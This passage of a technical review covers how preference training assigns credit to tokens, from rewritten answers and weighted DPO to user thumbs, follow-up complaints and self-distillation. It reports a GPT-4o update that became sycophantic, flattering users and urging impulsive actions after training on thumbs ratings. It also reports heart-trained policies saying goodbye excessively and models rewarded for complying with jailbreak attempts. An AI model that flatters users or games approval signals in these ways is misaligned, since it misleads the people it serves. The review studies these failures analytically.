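Rewriting can help without marked passages. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts. Training on pairs of original and revised answers raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by up to 7.65 points. As a control, they paired Llama's answers with ones GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, and every preference loss they tried lowered the score. The same stronger model wrote the preferred text in both cases, so the model's ability doesn't explain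 the difference.

However, even these revisions were not very local. The two answers in a pair shared 43 per cent of their combined distinct tokens, compared with 39 per cent for two independent answers from Llama. On a later version of the benchmark, the revised pairs produced a gain of 5.95 points, only slightly more than the 5.35 points from pairs of independent answers ranked by an LLM judge.

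CH-Wang and colleagues got their results with an 8-billion-parameter model and don't know whether the method would improve frontier models. A stronger model might rewrite more reliably, but it would also make fewer obvious mistakes for annotators to mark.

### Likelihood displacement

When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on stepwise edits, training could break down completely. One possible cause they mention is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability along with the rejected one.

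Razin and colleagues trace it to the way a language model chooses words. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector with the token's own vector. In a simplified example with one dimension, suppose the token vectors are −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". To make "No" more likely than "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, $-2-(-3)=+1$. A move of one unit changes the three scores by −2, −3 and +2, so "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both.

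The effect can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to other forms of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states at each token of the preferred response and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

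$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 preference pairs with different CHES scores. The preferred responses fell more in probability when the scores were higher. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall, so similar wording does not fully explain the breakdown. If two versions are almost identical, $H_w$ and $H_l$ are nearly equal and the score is close to zero, while a pair with a much longer rejected response can score higher.

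In the experiment that had unintentionally made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but gave a smaller improvement.

Two other papers propose different mechanisms. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) argues that when two tool calls differ in a single parameter, their gradients can nearly cancel, leaving almost no DPO update. *ECHO* (2026) attributes a collapse in the model's vocabulary to a shared shift in its hidden states that builds up during preference training. In its experiments, adding a term for the preferred response did not prevent the collapse. CH-Wang and colleagues did not report how the probabilities of their preferred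 versions changed, so the cause of the breakdown they observed remains unclear.

### The loss that worked

The loss that worked best for the rewrites lowers the preferred version's probability on purpose. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed it, along with a companion that raises that probability. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for DPO's implicit scores of the preferred and rejected versions, the two losses are

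$$\mathcal L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l).$$

CH-Wang and colleagues tried both, as well as DPO and a variant called DPO-Positive. APO-down performed best on validation data for every kind of rewritten pair. This suggests that whether a fall in the preferred version's probability does harm depends on which responses become more likely in its place.

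It also complicates the idea that a local pair shows training what to change. At the start of training, both scores are zero, and the formulas give the following pushes on the log-probability of each part of the text, in units of $\beta$:

| Loss | Shared opening | New wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| APO-zero | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| APO-down | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

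DPO and APO-zero make no net update to the shared opening, because the contributions from the two versions cancel. APO-down penalises the entire rejected version, including three correct sentences about the tides, and at first does not directly raise the probability of the correction. As the gap between the versions grows, it lowers the probability of the new wording too, but by less than that of the old. The two versions differ only in the half-moon sentence, but APO-down also penalises text that nobody marked. The high Elo ratings are therefore weak evidence that precise credit assignment caused the improvement.

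D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-down when the policy already writes better responses than the preferred ones in the data. When they trained Llama on GPT-4-turbo's revisions, APO-zero worked best, and even the best version trained with APO-down scored 1.05 points below Llama's starting score. APO-down may have suited CH-Wang and colleagues' data because Llama wrote the rewrites itself and most of the intermediate versions still contained passages that annotators disliked.

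### Giving corrected passages more weight

Developers can also tell the loss directly which tokens matter. An early example is the work of Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, on models that describe images. These models often mentioned objects that were not there. Human annotators corrected the faulty segments in about 1,400 responses, with an average of 2.65 corrections per response. The corrected response became the preferred one, and training used DPO with a weighted log-probability:

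$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t\in\text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

$N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ was 5. If an annotator corrected 20 of 100 tokens in the tides answer, those 20 would carry 56 per cent of the weight instead of 20 per cent.

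The share of responses with invented details fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent on a test of 146 items. Ordinary DPO on the same corrected pairs reached 57.5 per cent, a difference of about three responses. Extra training on questions about images, without corrections, had already reduced the rate to 65.1 per cent. The corrections helped, but the weighting added little. Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrected responses worked about as well as 2,200 human rankings. But the rankings came from another project, so the amount of detail in the feedback was not the only difference.

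Weighting made more difference in a recent study of chatbots for autistic children. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, wanted the chatbot to stop agreeing with a child's mistakes or following every change of subject. They used language models to generate the children's replies and to rewrite the chatbot's responses, so that each pair contained a suitable response and one that gave in to the child. Their loss increases the weight of the changed tokens in the rejected response and reduces the weight of the shared ones. An expert judged how often three trained models avoided giving in:

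| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B (%) | Yi-1.5-9B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60.4 | 64.8 | 57.1 |
| DPO | 79.7 | 81.3 | 87.9 |
| Weighted DPO | 89.0 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

Ordinary DPO greatly improved the chatbot's behaviour, so it can work on rewritten pairs. It also shifted the probabilities of shared tokens, which was associated with repetitive text. However, these responses were only about 15 Chinese characters long, and a rewrite often replaced most of the text.

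In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with structured records, where two outputs may differ in one label but share all their punctuation and field names. DPO can widen the probability gap between the two records while making the correct label less likely. The researchers added a term that raises the probability of important tokens in the preferred record when the model's confidence in them is low, and their method outperformed the DPO variants they tested.

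### Masking sentences that did not cause the label

Mask-DPO, the factuality method of Gu and colleagues, works without rewrites. It takes two separate answers and leaves some sentences out of the loss. If $s_i$ is the $i$th sentence of an answer, the method computes

$$M_w = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in } y_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in } y_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})},$$

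and minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)$. True sentences in the rejected answer receive no direct penalty, although their probabilities can still change because all sentences share the model's parameters. A false sentence in the preferred answer is left out as well, so training neither rewards nor corrects it.

In the earlier comparison, the mask improved factuality over ordinary DPO, but a policy can also avoid false sentences by writing less. On biography questions, which were not in the training data, Mask-DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct facts from 30.3 to 39.4 per cent. The average number of false facts per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Unlike a mask, a rewrite shows the policy what to write in place of an error.

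But a rewrite also comes from a different prompt, which may harm training. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues let the model read a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. After training, 39.4 per cent of its sentences were true, compared with 49.2 per cent before. They suspect that the mismatch between the prompts caused the drop. CH-Wang and colleagues' model likewise saw the annotator's feedback only when it wrote the new versions, although each new version kept most of the old text.

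### Learning only from the correction

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, dropped the rejected response. They wanted Qwen3-32B to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as reasoning in Chinese or without commas. A script or GPT-5 finds the first violation and replaces it with a correction that averages less than two tokens. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until the reasoning complies.

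Training then maximises the probability of the corrected tokens, given the text before them. In the tides answer, the method would teach the model to continue "The largest tides come at" with "new" instead of "half". The rest of the answer would not be a target, although a penalty discourages drift from the model's original behaviour there.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate the same corrected texts in full, which allows a direct test of the effect of location. This model followed the instructions 40.3 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training. The model trained only on a fixed set of corrections reached 87 per cent, and collecting new corrections as the model improved raised the result to 97 per cent. GRPO with a reward for complying reached 64 per cent. On instructions not used in training, the model trained on fixed corrections scored 68.4 per cent and the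 one that imitated whole texts scored 5 per cent. Training on the corrections reduced accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics from 61 to 57 per cent, while imitating whole texts left it unchanged.

Training on corrections beat imitation even without the penalty for drifting, so the penalty does not explain the advantage. Imitating a whole text mostly teaches the model to repeat what it already wrote, and the few corrected tokens have little effect. This may also be why fine-tuning on complete rewrites left Llama's Elo rating unchanged in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. When they compared stepwise edits with full rewrites, they varied only the number of corrections in a pair, whereas Yakovleva and colleagues varied whether the uncorrected text counted as a target.

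The instructions in this experiment are unusually easy to check, and none of the corrections came from people. When the error is a misplaced comma, it is clear what the feedback refers to. An annotator who highlights 79 words and ticks "It lacks depth or useful detail" leaves the editor much more to interpret.

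## Thumbs and follow-up messages from chat users

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes rarely explain what they think of an answer. They may click a thumb, type another message or do nothing. Unlike a thumb, a message can identify its referent exactly, as in "No, the largest tides come at new moon".

The thumb sits under one response, but companies keep more than that response. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation after a user clicks a thumb. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* describes a similar practice, in which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. If a user rates the tides answer badly because of an earlier refusal, the record includes the refusal but doesn't link it to the rating.

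### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

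OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

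The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Neither account describes a version without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

The episode shows a risk of training on coarse approval signals, but referent ambiguity may not have been the cause. Someone who clicks thumbs-up because the chatbot agreed with them may know exactly what they liked. As with people's preference for lists, a reward model that learns to favour agreement has learned a real preference. Ambiguity would matter if users approved of useful advice that happened to come with flattery. OpenAI's accounts don't distinguish between these explanations.

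More feedback of the same kind did not reveal the problem before release. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Hearts at the end of a conversation

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains a clearer example of a misplaced referent. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a response, and about 0.1 per cent of responses get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would get hearts, then trained Llama policies on a mixture of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

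In a live test with at least a million prompts per policy, the policy trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than one trained without the heart reward. It also said goodbye too often. "Bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its responses, compared with 0.72 per cent of the other policy's, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. It asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and its average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28.

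The cause was in the training data, where responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Han and colleagues found that users generally gave hearts to close a conversation. A heart on "Bye! Take care" may therefore express thanks for the whole conversation, even though it is recorded as feedback on the goodbye. Some users may also like warm farewells and mean the heart for the goodbye itself.

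This was hard to predict from the usual tests. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

Han and colleagues recognised that a reaction at the end of a conversation might be about an earlier turn. They tested a related problem, that users give hearts and thumbs to single responses instead of pairs. From each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data, they kept one response at random and labelled it accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3 per cent less accurate at choosing between two responses than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

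This is reassuring about the missing comparison, but it doesn't show that a reward model can identify which turn a label is about. The original annotators compared two responses to the same conversation, so every label was already about the last response.

### Who gives feedback

When only one response in a thousand gets a heart, the people who click may differ from those who don't. *Working with AI* (2025), which analyses thumbs from users of Microsoft's Copilot, warns that people doing some kinds of task may be more critical than people doing others. A low approval rate could then reflect who is rating more than the quality of the answers.

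Suppose 1,000 people read the tides answer and 100 notice the half-moon error. If 20 of those 100 click thumbs-down and nine of the other 900 click thumbs-up, 69 per cent of the ratings are negative, although 90 per cent of readers saw nothing wrong. This selection is useful because people who noticed the error are the most likely to respond.

Selection among raters is harmful when the most eager ones want something the developer should not provide. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied written feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot service, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these prompts were attempts to get around the model's safety training, and the users praised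 the model for complying.

The referent of such praise is clear, but rewarding it would teach the policy to comply with harmful requests. The heart data have a similar bias, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and removing some of the unsafe examples from its training data barely helped.

### What a follow-up message leaves out

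Users can express much more in a typed message than with a click, but they often leave out what they think of the last response. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models and privately record their reactions as they went. One user, preparing for a trip, thought that the chatbot's checklist was generic and that it overlooked the conference they were attending. In their next message, they asked for a structured breakdown and mentioned neither complaint.

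An LLM judge rated how well each message covered the user's reaction to the previous response, and the average was 2.00 on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). Three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also guessed the reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one. Their guesses averaged 2.54 for similarity to the reactions users had written.

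These averages are less informative about complaints than they seem, because 72 per cent of the reactions were simple approval, which users have little reason to mention before asking their next question. Counting only complaints, Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages from the same conversations.

They then had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory responses, guided by either the notes or the messages, and trained Qwen3.5-4B on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an LLM judge compares answers to difficult questions, the model trained with the notes won 47.9 per cent of comparisons and the one trained with the messages 44.0 per cent. The notes may have identified the faults better, but they also revealed more than twice as many unsatisfactory responses, so the gain could have come from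 the extra examples.

It can also be unclear whether a message is feedback at all. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Their categories were praise, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback:

- repeating or rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error and giving the correction
- pointing out an error without a correction
- asking for clarification

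The researchers agreed fairly well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.60. They counted 30 of the 34 second messages in WildChat as feedback, and 43 of 74 in LMSYS. Jin and colleagues used their own categories and found a very different pattern in the conversations they studied. Users extended an earlier task in 57.0 per cent of their messages, and tried again or asked for a revision in only 2.9 per cent.

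Besides the people and tasks, the definitions of feedback also differed. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of feedback. It could be a complaint about the missing label or just the user's next step. If it is the next step, a method that trains against the first plot penalises a response the user was happy with.

Liu and colleagues also assumed that each message was about the latest response, though they acknowledge that users may want to revise earlier responses. If the user in the tides conversation later asks about boats and then writes "That was wrong about the Moon", they would treat the complaint as feedback on the answer about boats.

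Automatic labelling adds errors of its own. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, the researchers agreed with only 61 per cent of its feedback labels, and it found only 36 per cent of the messages they considered feedback. Liu and colleagues needed this kind of automatic labelling to collect enough complaints for training.

### Rewriting answers after a complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write new responses in two ways, either from the user's request alone or from the request, the old response and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of responses or the other.

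GPT-4 graded the trained policies on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people for the test. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users, and Liu and colleagues used 500 of them.

| Conversations | Policy | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
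| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state clearly what they want. A policy that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit requests less closely.

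The training examples make this plausible because they pair the rewritten answer with the original question. If a user asks how tides work and then writes "I meant for sailing", the policy learns to respond to the original question with an answer about sailing. That user wanted this answer, but it is worse for most other people who ask how tides work.

Another possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini was given the old response only for the rewrites that used the complaint. Those old responses mostly came from much weaker models, such as Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4o-mini may have kept some of their faults. A third set of rewrites, using the old response but no complaint, would have separated the effect of the complaint from the effect of the old response.

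Liu and colleagues also had a reward model compare the two versions directly. When given only the original request, it preferred the version that used the complaint in 19 per cent of cases from LMSYS and 9 per cent from WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48 and 44 per cent. Much of the apparent disadvantage therefore came from leaving out the complaint, although the version that used it still didn't win more often than the other.

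### One known error in each answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that the usual evaluations hide their value. To test this, they needed answers with a known fault. They took 500 hard questions from Arena-Hard, on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3. For each answer, Gemini 3 Flash produced four damaged versions with one error each:

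- a reversed cause and effect
- a missing crucial detail
- a wrong name, number or other entity
- a reversed logical condition

In one example, the damaged answer left out part of a database command, so the command would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Human checkers confirmed that the planted error made the answer wrong in 92 per cent of a sample of 64.

Gemini also wrote three messages about each error, in the style of a hurried user. For the tides answer, these might be "It's new and full moon, not half moon", "Are you sure about half moon?" and "Wrong." A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the damaged answers with one of these messages or none. Both models saw the damaged answer in every condition, so the comparison avoids the difference in context that complicates Liu and colleagues' result. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro,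 checked whether each revision had fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Large model, errors fixed (%) | Small model, errors fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| The problem named | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| The fix given | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Naming the problem, instead of only saying "something is wrong", does the most to settle the referent. It added 3.1 points for the large model and 6.4 for the small one. Also giving the fix added another 2.8 points for the large model and 14.9 for the small one. The small model often needed the right answer as well as a description of the problem.

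The gains look small for the large model because it left few errors even without feedback. A bare complaint removed 25 per cent of those errors, naming the problem removed 47 per cent, and giving the fix removed 68 per cent. For the small model, the figures are 20, 33 and 62 per cent.

The two middle rows come from 400 answers per model and the others from 2,000, so small differences between rows are uncertain. In a separate set of results for the large model, the rate without feedback was lower, at 81.7 per cent. The bare complaint raised it by 3.2 points, and naming the problem raised it by 9.2. For reversed causes and effects, the bare complaint lowered the rate from 84.8 to 79.6 per cent, though a difference of this size in about 100 answers could be due to chance.

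The large model reached 86.3 per cent without feedback, which suggests that a capable model can often identify what a thumbs-down refers to when the answer contains one objective error. This is a favourable case, because real answers may have several faults and a complaint about tone would be much harder to guess.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first used a language model to remove complaints that reflected only one user's needs, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and 48 per cent passed this filter. With the complaint, the large model's success rate rose from 70 to 89 per cent and the small model's from 26 to 53 per cent.

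These results are less reliable. The automatic check agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). There, it also tested only whether the revision addressed the complaint, which gives an advantage to a model that has seen the complaint, even if the user was mistaken.

### Judges that miss the repair

If complaints help models fix errors, an LLM judge should prefer the revisions that use the complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed well suited to judging, because it chose the original answer over the damaged one in 96.6 to 99.4 per cent of cases, depending on the type of error.

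But when it compared the large model's two revisions of each damaged answer, it preferred the one written without feedback in 37.8 per cent of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2 per cent, with ties in the rest. This may not be a mistake, because both revisions had usually fixed the error and the one without feedback could be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore selected the cases in which, according to the automatic check, only the revision with feedback had fixed the error.

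| Answers revised | Model | Cases | Chose the repaired answer (%) | Chose the other (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 205 | 54.6 | 39.0 | 6.3 |
| Planted errors | Small | 574 | 80.8 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| Real conversations | Large | 215 | 34.0 | 62.8 | 3.3 |
| Real conversations | Small | 274 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 5.5 |

The 205 cases selected for the large model are hard, since it had failed to find or fix the error without help. But hard errors can't account for the whole drop in the judge's accuracy from at least 96 to 54.6 per cent. Even if every case in which the judge failed to choose the original in the first test had been among those 205, the judge would still have been right in more than three quarters of those cases.

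A likelier explanation is that the planted error stands out because the original and its damaged version are otherwise nearly identical. Two revisions can differ in wording, structure and detail throughout, so one corrected line is easy to miss. Revisions written without feedback also contained more changes to style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favoured this polish.

They tried to combine polish with correction by revising the large model's unsuccessful revisions again, with or without the complaint. The judge preferred the versions revised twice without the complaint, by 57.3 to 28.9 per cent. In 123 cases, only the version that used the complaint had fixed the error, and the judge chose that version 34.2 per cent of the time.

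The judge's ability also matters. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7 per cent of the time if it could fix the error without help, and 72.2 per cent of the time if it had needed feedback. Human feedback may therefore be most useful for the errors that a similar model is least able to judge. By contrast, in a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the only repaired answer 95.2 per cent of the time.

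Selecting cases this way also concentrates the automatic check's mistakes. Without feedback, the large model fixed about 1,700 of the 2,000 planted errors. If the check wrongly failed only 3 per cent of these revisions, around 50 of the 205 selected cases could contain two repaired answers. The judge would have no reason to prefer the answer written with feedback in those cases, so 54.6 per cent would understate its accuracy. This problem is worse for the real conversations, where the check agreed poorly with people, so the 34 per cent figure is weak evidence that the judge was wrong.

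In the researchers' small trial, people also struggled to compare the revisions, so human judgments did not settle the question. The responses were so long that small details were hard to track, and many required specialist knowledge. A person choosing between two long answers may therefore overlook the same local repair as an LLM judge.

Judges can do better when asked to look for errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), they checked answers against source documents in which the researchers had altered some passages. When a judge reported an error, it cited one of the altered passages 94.0 to 98.5 per cent of the time, though this doesn't count errors the judges missed. The task has been harder for judges without such a source. In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, was right only 60 per cent of the time when it compared scientific answers with subtly altered versions.

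### Can judge bias explain the conflicting results?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute Liu and colleagues' poor results for feedback to this weakness in evaluation. This is plausible for the direct comparisons between rewritten responses, where a reward model may have missed the repairs. It is less convincing for WildBench, where Mistral scored almost 20 points lower when trained on rewrites that used WildChat complaints. A judge that misses small repairs could hide an improvement, but that would not readily explain such a large drop.

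The studies also filtered complaints differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that applied to only one user, about half of the total, whereas Liu and colleagues kept them in their training data. Liu and colleagues' policies may have learned to meet needs that most people don't have, which would lower the policies' scores even with a perfect judge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised existing answers and did not train any models. They found that a specific complaint helps a model correct the answer that drew the complaint. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but a policy trained on the corrected tides answer might still make similar mistakes about other subjects.

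To test this, researchers could train one copy of a policy on revisions written with users' complaints and another on revisions written without them, using only complaints that would apply to any user. They could then count factual errors in each copy's answers to new questions, instead of asking a judge which answer is better overall. The same test would work for methods that train directly on the follow-up message, without a rewritten answer.

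## Turning a written comment into token-level credit

To learn from a comment such as "No, the largest tides come at new moon", a training algorithm needs a number for each token. One way to get these numbers is to have a language model list the phrases the comment is about, then reward or penalise those phrases. Another is to show the policy the comment and measure how the probability of each token in its old answer changes.

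### From a critique to rewarded phrases

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to criticise responses and quote the phrases that most helped or harmed each one. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then learns to write such critiques and phrase lists for new responses. During PPO training, this reward model judges every response the policy writes. Each token in a phrase it lists as good earns +1, each token in a phrase it lists as poor earns −1, and all others earn 0.

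For the tides answer, the critique might be that the account of gravity is clear but that the largest tides come at new and full moon. The reward model could then list "The Moon's gravity is the main cause" as good and "The largest tides come at half moon" as poor. The accurate clause about right angles would get 0. A critique can also include complaints that a form with fixed categories would leave out.

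Omissions are harder to handle. In one of the paper's examples, the critique was that a summary left out a character's worry that a manuscript might be rejected. GPT-4o marked the phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. Its instructions for summaries allowed it to do this if something more important could have taken a phrase's place. This links the omission to specific phrases, but it penalizes phrases that may be accurate.

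### How well the phrases matched

Wang and colleagues compared the reward model's phrases with GPT-4o's on three tasks. In the table, precision is the share of the reward model's marked tokens that GPT-4o marked the same way. Recall is the share of GPT-4o's marked tokens that the reward model also marked.

| Task | Good, precision | Good, recall | Poor, precision | Poor, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
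| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Open questions | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The reward model matched GPT-4o least well on faults in answers to open questions. More than half of the tokens it penalised there were ones that GPT-4o had not penalised. The phrase overlap index was 0.40 for good phrases and 0.27 for poor ones. Of the 528 phrases that the reward model marked as poor, 167 exactly matched one of the 812 that GPT-4o marked as poor.

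Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update while a missed token only makes it sparser. By that standard, the penalties on open questions are the weakest part of the method.

People judged the phrases more favourably. Three annotators checked 100 responses per task and found the phrases correct and justified by the critique in 82 per cent of cases for open questions, 86 per cent for summaries and 94 per cent for code. But accepting someone else's marks is easier than choosing the same ones independently.

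GPT-4o also had an advantage over a reader of someone else's comment, because it wrote the critique and chose the phrases together. Wang and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o's critiques with the human-written feedback in the summary data. The resulting summaries scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, compared with 0.291 with GPT-4o's critiques. Human comments therefore seem to work about as well, although this score doesn't show whether the rewarded phrases were the ones the commenters had in mind.

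### Results with and without an explanation

The next table compares Text2Grad with PPO training that uses a single score per response. For the middle row, GPT-4o listed phrases without first explaining its judgment.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code problems solved (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Phrases, no explanation | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
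| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

Without the explanations, phrase rewards did worse than a single score on code and on AlpacaEval, which suggests that precise rewards in the wrong places can do more harm than vague ones.

Small changes to the rewards also mattered. When Wang and colleagues kept the phrases but gave their first tokens more weight, the score for summaries fell to 0.253, below that of ordinary PPO. When they labelled tokens individually, about 70 per cent of tokens received a label, including many function words, and the score fell to 0.196.

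The comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of reward location. On summaries and open questions, PPO's reward model learned from existing preference data, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's critiques, which may be better judgments. As with Fine-Grained RLHF, a run with the total reward delivered at the last token would separate the effect of location from the effect of better judgments.

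### Comparing probabilities with and without a comment

Self-distillation does not need a list of phrases. It trains a model to match its own predictions when it is also shown extra information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as that information. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $i$ of its response, based on the conversation and the tokens before it. Let $p_i^{+}$ be the probability it gives to the same token when it also sees the user's message. The advantage of the token is

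$$A_i = \log\frac{p_i^{+}}{p_i}.$$

The model processes its old response twice, without writing anything new. The second time, the prompt also includes the user's message and an instruction to use it as a guide. Each token gets a positive advantage if it becomes more probable the second time and a negative one if it becomes less probable.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

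| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have ended after "YES". The last two words receive almost none, because they are still likely once the model has written ", water". The log ratio can therefore identify the choice that led to the fault, whereas a person who highlighted everything after "YES" would have marked all four tokens equally.

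Training can use these numbers as advantages in an ordinary policy-gradient update. It can also move the policy's whole distribution at each position towards the distribution the policy produces when given the message. In the example, this second update would also directly raise the probability of ending the answer after "YES". The two updates are the same on average for responses sampled from the current policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the first.

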